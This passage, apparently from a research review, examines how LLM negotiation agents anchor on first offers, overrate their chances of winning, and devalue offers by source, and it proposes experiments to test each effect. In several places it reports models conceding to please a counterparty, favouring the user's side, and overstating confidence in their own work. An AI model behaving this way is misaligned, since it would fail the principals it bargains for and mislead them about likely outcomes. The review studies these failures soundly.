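Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce tested this kind of understanding in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026). Two agents negotiated the sale of a car on ten terms, including price, model, warranty and delivery date. Each agent had private weights setting the importance of each term. In some conditions, one or both agents also received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, with 100 negotiations per condition.

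The informed agents' written reasoning usually identified the other side's main priorities correctly by the middle of the talks, but this did not reliably help them. Giving the seller information about the buyer lowered the seller's average result from 0.446 to 0.402 and raised the buyer's from 0.650 to 0.719, on a scale where 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is the agent's ideal deal.

The sellers had used their knowledge to please the buyer. A good negotiator trades something the other side values for something it values more itself. In this experiment, when agents moved an offer towards what they thought the other side wanted, they usually gained nothing on their own top priorities. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior didn't get a noticeably higher price in return.

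Cosentino and colleagues then required the agents, before each concession, to name something to demand in return. The offers looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient. When both sides were informed, the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%.

In 123 deals for a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price either agent proposed and had little to do with the weight the agents gave to price. This is a correlation, since the experiment did not assign opening prices at random, but it is hard to reconcile with skilled bargaining. A buyer that gives most weight to the warranty should be willing to pay more to get it than one that gives most weight to price.

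### Do harsher openings lose deals?

Oh and colleagues come close to testing whether an extreme anchor prevents deals or only changes the price. Their experiment varies how a camera sale opens in AgoraBench, their set of simulated markets. The table shows the average price each buyer paid.

| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $445 | $432 | $423 |
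| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470 | $455 | $435 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481 | $476 | $486 |

All three buyers paid $5 to $15 less when the seller opened $30 lower. Two paid even less when they made the first offer themselves, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid more. These are averages of only ten negotiations each.

The results don't list agreement rates, but they can be estimated from the buyers' scores. Oh and colleagues score each buyer on its savings and whether it got the product it wanted, and a failed negotiation counts as zero. In a camera negotiation they print, the seller's cost is $400 and the buyer's budget is $500. If the same limits apply here, the average prices imply what each score would have been if every negotiation had succeeded. Comparing those with the actual scores suggests agreement rates of roughly 87% to 95% when the seller opened at $550, and close to 100% when it opened at $520.

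That is about two extra failures in 30 negotiations, which could easily be chance. The two opening offers are also too similar to show what happens when an offer is outrageous.

In another comparison from the same study, Oh and colleagues went much further and replaced the buyer's own choice of offers with a fixed schedule that started at 50% of the budget and rose steadily to 100%. The seller was DeepSeek-V3.2. Savings here are the budget minus the price, averaged over negotiations that ended in a deal.

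| Buyer | Agreement rate, own offers | Agreement rate, schedule | Savings per deal, own offers | Savings per deal, schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 99.6% | 50.4% | $23 | $50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 12.2% | $14 | $52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.8% | 67.1% | $6 | $61 |

Language models lose deals when one side opens very low and concedes on a rigid timetable. If failed talks count as zero savings, this strategy increased the buyer's savings a lot for Claude and slightly for GPT-5.1, but cut them by more than half for DeepSeek.

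This resembles the human pattern, but it need not have the same cause. With a $500 budget, the schedule opens at $250 and does not reach a seller's cost of $400 until 60% of the way through. A seller that receives repeated offers below cost may reasonably conclude that the buyer can't afford the camera, and leave without anger. According to Oh and colleagues, DeepSeek sellers quit early, while Gemini 1.5 Pro sellers kept negotiating for a long time and often still failed to agree. The schedule also sets every later offer, so we can't attribute the failures to the low opening alone.

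In less extreme conditions, which side opens seems to have little effect on whether the negotiators reach a deal. Liang and Xu's agents reached one in 98.4% of negotiations when the buyer opened and 99.4% when the seller did.

On present evidence, anchoring in language models produces lopsided deals much more often than impasses. When one side names a number first, the other side mostly moves towards it. This can still hurt the principal, and an agent that follows an anchor past its reservation value will accept a losing deal. Anchoring could cause an impasse if each agent fixed on a different number and refused to move, but the buyers that insisted on $225,000 mostly met sellers willing to come down to it.

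Models may also have learned to take offence at low offers, and existing tests may not have used offers insulting enough to show it. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for negotiating agents, already randomises how harsh a scripted opponent's first offer is. Researchers could use the same method with much harsher openings, keep the later offers the same, and record how often the agent walks out. They could also tell a seller agent the buyer's true budget. A seller that knows the buyer has $500 can't conclude that $250 is all the buyer can afford, so if it still walks out, it is behaving much more like an insulted person.

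## Overconfidence about winning

A party's reservation value depends on what it expects to happen without a deal. In a lawsuit, the alternative is usually a trial, so a party that overrates its chances in court will turn down offers it should accept. The participants in the lawsuit experiments on fairness disagreed about how much a judge would award. Litigants can also disagree about who will win, and people and language models are easy to compare on this question because both can state a probability.

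### When no settlement is left

Suppose the defendant must pay a fixed award, J, if the plaintiff wins at trial, and nothing otherwise. A trial costs the plaintiff C_p and the defendant C_d, whoever wins. The plaintiff puts its own chance of winning at p, and the defendant puts its own chance at q.

If both care only about money, the plaintiff expects pJ − C_p from a trial and should accept no less. The defendant expects a trial to cost (1 − q)J + C_d and should pay no more. They have room for a deal only if the first figure is no higher than the second, which works out as

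(p + q − 1)J ≤ C_p + C_d.

When the parties agree about the odds, p and q add up to 1, so the left side is zero and they can settle however small the cost of a trial. With an award of $100,000 and costs of $20,000 a side, they can settle only if p and q add up to no more than 1.4. Two litigants who both put their chances of winning at 70% can just settle, but at 71% they can't.

An error that both sides share does not prevent a deal, as when two copies of a model both lean towards a low price. If both litigants overrate the plaintiff's chances by 30 points, they can still settle, though on terms that favour the plaintiff.

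Bar-Gill (2002) derived the same condition in *The Success and Survival of Cautious Optimism* and compared two rules about legal costs. The example above uses the American rule, under which each side pays its own costs. Under the British rule, the loser pays both sides' costs, which raises the amount at stake in the example from $100,000 to $140,000. Two equally confident litigants can then settle only if neither puts its chances of winning above about 64%.

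Negotiators whose optimism still leaves room for a deal also get better terms, as in the house sale. Bar-Gill argues that slightly optimistic lawyers therefore do better on average than realists, win more clients and pass on their outlook to the junior lawyers they train. The argument rests on a theoretical model, not a study of lawyers' careers.

Optimists may delay settling even when a deal is available. *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism* (Vasserman and Yildiz, 2018) models disputes in which decisive evidence may arrive before the trial and each side expects it to help its own case. Suppose both litigants in a $100,000 case put their chances of winning at 64%, which leaves $12,000 of room for a deal. Each week there is a 10% chance that the evidence arrives, and waiting costs the two sides $1,000 in total. Because they disagree by 28 percentage points about what the evidence will show,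 they expect a combined benefit of 0.10 × 0.28 × $100,000 = $2,800 from waiting a week, which is more than the cost. If they have equal bargaining power, they keep waiting and settle on the eve of the trial, after paying for every week of delay.

### Final offers and trial lawyers

A litigant who claims an 80% chance of winning may simply have a good case, so the claim alone doesn't show overconfidence. Final-offer arbitration, which some American states use for pay disputes with public employees, avoids this problem. Each side submits a final offer, and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. Half of all final offers therefore succeed, so the two sides' estimates of their chances would average 50% if they were accurate.

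In *The Role of Perspective-Taking Ability in Negotiating under Different Forms of Arbitration* (Neale and Bazerman, 1983), 80 pairs of students negotiated with arbitration as the fallback. *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Bazerman and Farber, 1987) reports that the participants, on average, put the chance of the arbitrator choosing their final offer at 68%. In the trial example, two litigants that confident would have only $4,000 of room for a deal, compared with $40,000 if they agreed about the odds.

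Later experiments linked this optimism to failure to settle. *Expectations and Comparative Arbitration Institutions* (Dickinson, 2003) found that optimistic disputants made final offers that were further apart and settled less often, and that extra information did not fully correct their optimism. In *The Chilling Effect of Optimism* (Dickinson, 2006), optimism again widened the gap between offers under final-offer arbitration and led to more disputes.

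Professionals are overconfident too. Vasserman and Yildiz describe a survey by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues in which American lawyers with a case set for trial named a minimum goal and estimated their chance of reaching it. Those with at least ten years' experience estimated 63% on average, and 55% succeeded. Those with less experience estimated 64%, and 54% succeeded. The lawyers' confidence ranged from about 20% to about 90%, but it barely predicted their success rate, which was close to 50% at most levels of confidence. These figures don't fit directly into the settlement condition, because opposing lawyers can both reach their goals if those goals are modest.

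Bazerman and Farber doubted that optimism could explain most failed pay talks. If it did, parties should settle more often under the procedure with the wider bargaining zone, because it takes more optimism to eliminate a wider zone. They calculated that, if the two sides have identical expectations, the zone is wider under conventional arbitration, where the arbitrator may impose any award, than under final-offer arbitration. Yet parties settle more often under final-offer arbitration. This argument holds only if people are equally optimistic under both procedures. Bazerman and Farber accept that optimism can cause impasses, but not that it is a sufficient explanation.

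### Ten models bet on their own debates

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) measured the same kind of confidence in ten language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Two models argued opposite sides of a policy motion in three rounds: an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, each model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory and explained the bet. As in final-offer arbitration, one side's win is the other's loss, so accurate bets would average 50.

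The experiment had four versions with 60 debates each. In the first, different models faced each other. In the other three, a model debated a copy of itself and was told that its opponent was equally capable. In one of these three, Prasad and Nguyen also told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in another they showed each side the other's bets.

| Opponent | Opening bet | Closing bet | Debates with both sides above 75% at the end |
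|---|---|---|---|
| Different model | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Identical copy | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Identical copy, odds stated as even | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Identical copy, bets public | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Across all 240 debates, both sides ended above 75% in 32.5%. (By coincidence, both ended above 50% in 61.7% of the 240, the same figure as for the stricter test among different models.)

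The models began about as overconfident as people. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which American college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average. But the students' estimates varied far more, with a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with 8 among models. Many students must have expected to lose, whereas the models nearly always predicted a win.

Stating the odds helped, though the average of exactly 50.0% was partly luck. The model o3-mini bet 50 every time, but GPT-4o-mini averaged 57 and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36. After two more speeches the average had risen again, although the odds had not changed.

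Part of the rise may come from the models placing their bets just after writing their own speech for the round, before seeing their opponent's. They apparently didn't allow for the speech still to come, as a careful debater would. A lawyer might similarly feel most confident just after finishing a brief.

Confidence can also rise without an opponent. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tracked agents working together to answer questions. Their confidence rose by 5.5 points when the final answer was right and by 10.5 when it was wrong. It also rose after an agent changed its answer. In bargaining, an agent persuaded by the other side might therefore become just as sure of its new view, which would help the two agree.

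Prasad and Nguyen could not check the bets against results because their AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes gave the same debate different verdicts. The judges also chose the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time. This doesn't justify the models' bets, since if the opposing side really had a 70% chance of winning, the side supporting the motion should have bet 30.

Thinking about why they might lose limited models' overconfidence much as it does people's. In the human lawsuit experiments, disputants who listed the weaknesses in their own case became less biased. When Prasad and Nguyen told models to consider why their opponent might win, the models' confidence rose only from 67.0% to 70.1% during the debate.

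### The bets as beliefs about a trial

To see how much this overconfidence could matter, suppose two litigants held the models' average beliefs, again with an award of $100,000 and costs of $20,000 a side.

| Each side's belief that it will win | Plaintiff accepts no less than | Defendant pays no more than | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72.9% (different models, opening) | $52,900 | $47,100 | none; $5,800 apart |
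| 83.3% (different models, closing) | $63,300 | $36,700 | none; $26,600 apart |
| 64.1% (copies, opening) | $44,100 | $55,900 | $11,800 |
| 75.2% (copies, closing) | $55,200 | $44,800 | none; $10,400 apart |
| 57.1% (copies told the odds, closing) | $37,100 | $62,900 | $25,800 |

Judging by average beliefs, pairs of different models could not settle even at the start, while two copies of the same model could settle before they argued but not afterwards. Individual pairs may differ from the average, but when both sides put their chance of winning above 75%, their beliefs add up to more than 1.5, which exceeds the limit of 1.4 for a settlement. At least 61.7% of the pairs of different models would therefore have had no settlement available by the end.

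Prasad and Nguyen's debates are only an illustration, because betting on a debate differs from forecasting a trial. A debater is trying to win, and its own speeches help decide the result. A party weighing a settlement has to judge evidence that already exists, and it bears the losses if it judges badly. The debaters were also not offered money to stop.

The result also depends on each side's legal costs. At $30,000 a side, two litigants can settle as long as neither puts its chance of winning above 80%, so the copies could still settle after arguing. At $10,000 a side, the limit is 60%, and the copies could not have settled even before arguing.

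### Does confidence decide what an agent accepts?

The settlement condition assumes that parties act on their beliefs. A language model might state a high probability of winning and still accept a low offer, in which case its overconfidence would not prevent a settlement.

Experiments with factual questions suggest that confidence affects what models do. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option of declining to answer. All four declined more often on questions where they had been less confident the first time. In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers also altered the network's internal activity to raise or lower its confidence. Raising it made the model decline less often, which is evidence that the link is causal.

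The probability a model states may reflect its readiness to commit more than its judgement of the evidence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence. The models then chose whether to give the answer to a user or say they didn't know. Across eight combinations of model and question set, the ratings usually predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference was 0.13 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect prediction. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern.

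If debate bets work this way, a bet of 83% is a poor estimate of the chance of winning but a fair sign that the model will stand by its case. That would make an impasse more likely. But accepting $45,000 to drop a lawsuit, unlike declining to answer a quiz question, requires the model to compare its confidence with a price.

Agents that do research show a similarly close link between stated probabilities and conclusions. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents searched for a way to forecast investment returns in simulated data, then stated the chance that their method would beat a simple benchmark. In all 3,990 runs of the main experiments with commercial models, they reported a positive conclusion exactly when this probability was at least 50%, though they might have chosen the conclusion first and then a probability to match. When their conclusion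 was positive, the agents running on Opus, Sol and Terra put their chance of success at 59%, 69% and 66% on average, but succeeded 41%, 48% and 35% of the time.

Evidence from bargaining itself points the other way. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used its TERMS-Bench test to have 13 models haggle over a price with a simulated opponent. In every round, each model stated its beliefs about the opponent's reservation value, urgency and bargaining stance. For the newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the errors in these beliefs stayed level or grew over ten rounds, so these models learned little about their opponent by watching it bargain.

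More accurate beliefs hardly helped some agents either. Zhang and colleagues calculated the correct probabilities from the opponent's offers and messages and gave them to the agents. This closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's results and those of a near-optimal strategy, and it slightly worsened GPT-4o-mini's results. Revealing the opponent's actual characteristics closed the whole gap for Opus 4.7. The model could use facts about the opponent but not the probabilities that the settlement condition concerns. Cosentino and colleagues likewise found that agents could identify an opponent's priorities without benefiting from that knowledge.

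These beliefs were about the opponent, not about the chance of winning if talks failed. The reported errors also don't show whether the agents were too optimistic or too pessimistic.

In a direct test, researchers would give an agent a case file, ask it to estimate its chance of winning, and then make one settlement offer that it must accept or refuse. They could vary the offer to find the lowest amount the agent accepts and compare that amount with pJ − C_p. They could then tell the agent that its chance is 40% or 80% and check whether the lowest amount it accepts changes by the $40,000 the formula predicts.

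### Forecasts by models with no side to argue

Newer models are overconfident even about work that nobody has asked them to defend, so a negotiating agent may not get accurate odds of winning by asking a neutral copy of itself.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had coding agents attempt 100 software tasks, then asked a separate agent running on the same model how likely each solution was to be correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of the solutions worked. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Models also overestimate their success when they make predictions before starting work, by 13 to 41 percentage points for every model tested on two sets of computer tasks in *Blind Spots* (2026).

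Bias toward their own work doesn't explain these errors. When Kaddour and colleagues had models review each other's solutions, every pairing of reviewer and solver was overconfident. GPT rated its own solutions 23 points higher, but Gemini rated GPT's 19 points higher than its own.

Confidence does not always grow as work goes on. When an agent reviewed an unfinished attempt, Claude's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. It fell by similar amounts whether the attempt eventually succeeded or failed, so the later estimates predicted the outcome no better than the earlier ones. The steady rise in the debates may therefore come from arguing a case rather than from long tasks in general.

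These reviewers may simply tend to say that things will work. If two agents in a lawsuit had the same habit, both would lean towards yes when asked "Will your side win?", and their estimated chances of winning would add up to more than 1. They would also lean towards yes if asked "Will the plaintiff win?", but they would then share the same error and could still settle. Asking each agent both questions would help to separate a bias towards its own side from a bias towards yes.

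Telling reviewers to look for faults made them less overconfident. The instruction lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points for good solutions and 12 for bad ones, so GPT became no better at telling them apart. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further for bad solutions, though the difference could be chance. Models don't need to get better at telling good from bad to settle, because lowering both sides' confidence by the same amount is enough to reduce p + q.

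A neutral model does better when it has a good outside forecast. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four agents' forecasts of 104 football matches with the betting market. The correlations ranged from 0.97 to 0.99, and all four agents picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches. The agents seem mostly to have repeated the market's odds, so these results are weak evidence of their own judgement. But two negotiators who both repeated the same outside forecast would disagree very little about their chances of winning.

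Software can forecast the outcomes of some lawsuits. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract information from the filings in 102,721 American civil cases. They then trained a separate statistical model to predict whether each case would end in a win for the plaintiff, a loss or a settlement. The statistical model was right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always guessing a settlement. When it gave a win or a loss more than a 90% chance, it was right at least 95% of the time, but it was that confident for only one filing in twenty.

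Cases that were moderately hard to predict settled most often. More than half of the filings with fairly low uncertainty came from cases that eventually settled, compared with about a third of the most uncertain filings and a quarter of the most predictable. Parties may more easily hold conflicting hopes about an outcome when it is hard to predict. However, Lera and colleagues warn that part of this pattern results from how they measured uncertainty.

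A shared forecast could prevent an impasse even when the outcome of a case is hard to predict. If both agents adopt the same probability that the plaintiff will win, p and q add up to 1 whether or not the forecast is accurate, and any cost of trial leaves room for a deal. An inaccurate forecast would only change the settlement amount. But both agents have to adopt the forecast, and in the neighbours' and roommates' disputes described earlier, GPT-4.1 accepted a neutral verdict somewhat more often when it favoured the user. If each agent trusted the forecast only when it favoured its own side, they would disagree again.

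## Devaluing an offer because of who made it

Two negotiators can agree about their odds in court and still fail to settle if each distrusts whatever the other proposes. Lee Ross, a psychologist at Stanford University, and Constance Stillinger described this problem in the late 1980s and called it reactive devaluation. Researchers demonstrate it by attributing the same proposal to different sources and comparing how people rate it.

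### The same proposal from different authors

Stillinger and colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for drastic cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. When the researchers attributed the plan to President Ronald Reagan, 90% of people judged it even-handed or favourable to the United States. The figure was 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Most of the gap between the two leaders therefore came from distrust of the opponent, since the figure for the analysts was only 10 points below Reagan's but 36 points above Gorbachev's.

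Another study took place during a dispute at Stanford over the university's investments in apartheid South Africa. Students rated plans for selling these investments before and after the university announced what it would do. They rated the plans, including the one the university eventually chose, more highly while the plans were still hypothetical. Bland and Ross's definition of reactive devaluation covers this case too, because it includes any tendency to think less of a concession once someone offers it, especially an adversary.

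Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, applied the method to an ongoing conflict. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from the Israeli government. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side.

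Who counted as the other side depended on more than nationality. Jewish hawks seem to have treated their own Israeli government, which was dovish at the time, somewhat like an opponent. They thought a proposal under its name was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, while Jewish doves did not.

Maoz and colleagues' third study examined whether people interpret a proposal's terms differently depending on who proposed them. For example, a reader might take "gradual withdrawal" to mean two years in an ally's plan and twenty in an enemy's. Readers who attribute the plan to an ally would then be rating a different proposal from readers who attribute it to an enemy, although the words are identical.

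### What an opponent's offer gives away

Some of this suspicion is sensible, because opponents usually propose what suits them, and that may be bad for the recipient. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010) argues that the belief "what is good for them is bad for us" is not necessarily irrational when a proposal's value is uncertain, citing Maoz and colleagues and Ross's *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995).

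A simple calculation separates the sensible part from the rest. Suppose a contract contains an unclear clause that will either earn a supplier $10,000 or cost it $5,000, with equal probability. From an author who knows nothing more than the supplier, the clause is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $5,000 = $2,500.

Now suppose the customer wrote it and knows which way it will go. The customer would propose the clause 40% of the time if it were good for the supplier and 60% of the time if it were bad. The fact that the customer proposed it lowers the chance that it is good from 50% to 40%, and its expected value to

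0.4 × $10,000 − 0.6 × $5,000 = $1,000.

A rational supplier therefore marks the clause down by $1,500 and still signs. If a supplier marks it down by $3,000, the extra $1,500 is bias, and the supplier may refuse the deal because it now values the clause at −$500.

The arms-control study can't show how much of the drop in ratings was reasonable. Some of it was, because Gorbachev probably knew things about Soviet weapons that a pedestrian in America did not.

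Ward, Atkins and colleagues (2011), in *Affirming The Self To Promote Agreement With Another*, found evidence that people devalue an offer more than the information in it justifies. Participants devalued a concession that a professor had offered relative to one that the professor had not. They did this significantly less if they had first focused on a value important to them. Thinking about one's values provides no information about a professor's motives, so the part of the devaluation that disappeared was probably not a reasonable inference from the offer. Ward and colleagues ruled out distraction and better mood as explanations and concluded that the cause was motivational.

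A language model could easily learn from text that opponents' offers deserve suspicion, and it could apply that lesson correctly. To reproduce people's excessive suspicion, it would need either something like the motive behind it or a tendency to imitate people who have that motive.

### How much devaluation a deal can survive

Reactive devaluation shrinks the bargaining zone less than self-serving bias of the same size, because only the side receiving an offer has a reason to distrust it. In the house sale, where the bargaining zone ran from $225,000 to $235,000, self-serving errors of $6,000 on each side left no room for a deal. If each side instead subtracts $6,000 from the value of any offer the other makes, the seller will accept an offer of $231,000 or more from the buyer. The buyer can afford $235,000, which leaves $4,000 of room for a deal.

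The two sides' discounts are therefore not added together, even when two copies of the same model negotiate. The discount is dangerous because the party making the offer doesn't know about it. A buyer who offers $230,000, halfway between the two reservation values, expects a quick yes. The seller treats the offer as if it were $224,000 and refuses. If the buyer takes the refusal as proof that the seller is greedy and leaves, the talks end in impasse.

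A mediator could help by proposing the same $230,000. If neither party distrusts the mediator, neither subtracts anything.

### Four models rate statements by named authors

The closest evidence about language models comes from ratings of political statements. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a model from the French company Mistral write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions. One condition named no author, and the others credited the statement to a person, to a person from China, France or the United States, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models by name.

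When the prompt named no author, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rater and writer. The table shows how many percentage points the rating changed when the prompt named one. The first column covers only topics in international relations (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza), where the Chinese label had its largest effect.

| Rating model | "A person from China", international relations | "An LLM", all topics |
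|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 | −0.5 |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 | −0.3 |
| Mistral | −4.5 (not significant) | −0.9 |
| o3-mini | −2.6 | +0.6 |

Across all topics, the Chinese label lowered DeepSeek's ratings by 6.2 points, the largest drop of the four, although DeepSeek is a Chinese company. Individual cases were far more extreme. DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China".

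DeepSeek explained that it rejected the statement because a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China, and the statement departed from it. This reasoning differs from the Gorbachev effect, which the result resembles at first sight. Grok 2 reasoned in the same way about an American author. It rated a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 95% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from the USA", because the statement did not fit the American system.

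Germani and Spitale suggest that the models judge a statement from the viewpoint they expect its author to hold. If so, the models penalize authors who say something out of character, rather than authors they oppose. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements under the Chinese label (1.2 points) and slightly less under the American one (1.5 points).

Three of the four models also gave lower ratings on average when the prompt named them as the author, whether or not they had written the statement. DeepSeek gave one of Grok 2's statements on Taiwan 50% when no author was named and 0% when told that it had written the statement. People who devalue an opponent's proposals, by contrast, usually favor proposals from their own side.

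These ratings would predict behaviour in a negotiation only loosely, because a seller can disagree with everything in a buyer's letter and still take the money. The prompts also gave the model no side in a dispute and nothing to lose, so none of the labelled authors was an opponent. A habit of penalising surprises could still matter in bargaining. An agent that expects stingy opponents might discount a generous offer more than a mean one because the generous offer is unexpected. Germani and Spitale tested statements rather than offers, but their results make this worth testing.

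### Group labels when generosity has a price

Experiments that assign agents to arbitrary groups more closely resemble a conflict between two sides. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 agents into two groups and had each agent split points between two others, so that more for one always meant less for the other. Agents favoured members of their own group. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the other group consisted entirely of humans, this bias disappeared. An agent might therefore treat a human's offer differently from the same offer made by another agent.

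Agents in such experiments usually give up nothing by favouring their own group. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested whether this matters, using 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. Eight agents belonged to two groups with meaningless names, such as Circle and Square. In one version of the task, an agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. In the second version, it could also keep points for itself, so giving points to its group meant having fewer of its own.

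The table gives the extra points out of ten that went to the agent's own group. The last column shows how much favouritism increased when the agents could also see a log of ten earlier rounds.

| Model | Label alone, giving is free | Label alone, giving is costly | Added by history, giving is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.86 | 1.55 | 4.76 |
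| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6-astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

The label had much less effect when agents had to give from their own points. This is partly because agents without a history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, which left them fewer to favour anyone with. But Chen also found that GPT-4.1-mini stopped giving everything to one side. More than half of its splits were ten to nothing in the free task, but none were when it gave from its own points.

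Chen then replaced the real history with invented ones. When the history showed everyone dividing points equally, favouritism fell to between 0 and 1.6 points in all 15 OpenAI models. When it showed the agent's own group favouring the other group, all 15 models favoured the other group too. Even GPT-6-astra, which had split its points equally in nearly every real game, favoured its own group by 5.6 points when the history showed each group favouring itself. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they observe and have no fixed preference for their own side. Claude Opus 5.5 was a partial exception, since it copied generosity towards the other group but barely copied favouritism towards its own.

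An individual's record could also outweigh group membership. In one invented history, one member of the agent's own group had been stingy to it and one outsider had been generous. The 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest still favored their own group. A strong model might similarly trust a fair offer from an opponent that had dealt fairly before.

The reverse also held, and here Chen's agents came closest to reactive devaluation. Two named members of an agent's own group targeted it for five rounds, then either apologised or returned the points they had taken. Fourteen rounds later, victims running on the strong models still gave them about 0 points out of 10. The apology or repayment did little for the two offenders, although it partly restored the victim's attachment to the group as a whole. But the victims were responding to the offenders' past conduct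 and not merely to their names, and they never had to accept or refuse anything from them.

If Chen's results carry over to bargaining, a log of hostile dealings may make an agent value an offer much less, but the words "the opposing party" alone may have little effect when the agent would lose a lot by refusing. Reactions to hostile messages during talks are a separate matter, because those messages can change the opponent's likely behaviour as well as the agent's opinion of its offers.

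### The same offer from three authors

None of these studies varied only who made an offer and measured whether a model accepted it. Two experiments on bargaining itself give only hints, because neither compared an opponent's offer with the same offer from someone else. Some buyers in Takenami and colleagues' experiment were more satisfied after a high opening offer, so they did not seem to distrust the seller's concessions. Liang and Xu's agents nearly always reached a deal.

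Existing experiments on people have measured the right kind of outcome. In *Psychological Barriers to Litigation Settlement*, Korobkin and Guthrie (1994) ran nine experiments in which nearly 450 participants chose between accepting a settlement offer and going to trial. Reactive devaluation was one of the three psychological causes of impasse they studied.

A version for language models could use the $100,000 lawsuit from the discussion of overconfidence, with trial costs of $20,000 a side. The plaintiff's agent would learn from its prompt that the plaintiff has a 50% chance of winning, so a trial is worth $50,000 − $20,000 = $30,000 to the plaintiff. The agent would then receive one cash offer and have to accept it or go to trial. In four separate conditions, the prompt would attribute the offer to the defendant, to a neutral mediator, to the plaintiff's own lawyer or to no one.

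As in the test proposed for overconfidence, the experimenters would find the lowest offer each agent accepts. If an agent accepts $31,000 from the mediator but requires at least $37,000 from the defendant, it is discounting the defendant's offer by $6,000. Each decision needs a fresh copy of the model, since an agent that had seen the same offer in another version might try to be consistent.

Cash removes doubt about what the terms mean, but the author can still reveal other things:

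- A defendant who offers $37,000 may know that its case is weak. The prompt should therefore say that both sides have seen all the evidence and that the 50% figure already takes it into account.
- An agent may refuse in the hope of a better offer, which is a strategy and not a judgement of the offer. The prompt should make clear that no other offer will follow.
- A proposal from the plaintiff's own lawyer is also advice to accept it. In one set of trials, the agent should learn that the lawyer, the mediator and the defendant all support the figure, so that only the identity of the person who first proposed it changes.

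With these controls, a rational agent would accept the same amounts from everyone. A lower acceptance rate for the defendant's offers would show the excess devaluation that Ward and colleagues found in people. A second set of trials could replace the cash with a settlement that includes unclear terms, such as a promise of future business. Some discount would then be reasonable, and the experimenters could calculate its size if they told the agent how often defendants make such promises when they intend to keep them and when they don't. An agent that discounted only the unclear terms, and by about the right amount, would be making a sensible inference rather than showing a human bias.

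The test should also vary what agents know about the defendant's earlier dealings, because Chen's agents responded to history much more than to labels. Some agents would see no record, some a record of fair offers, and some a record of broken promises. If agents that saw no record still discounted the defendant's offer, that would be the best evidence that models had learned to distrust opponents simply for being opponents.

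Finally, the experimenters would need to run full negotiations to find out whether devaluation causes impasses. With trial costs of $20,000 a side, the bargaining zone runs from $30,000 to $70,000, and a defendant could overcome a $6,000 discount by offering more. At $2,000 a side, the zone is only $48,000 to $52,000, and the same discount would rule out every offer the defendant could sensibly make. Half of the pairs would exchange offers directly. In the other half, a mediator would present the same offers as its own proposals, without revealing which side had suggested them. If devaluation causes impasses, the mediated pairs should settle more often.

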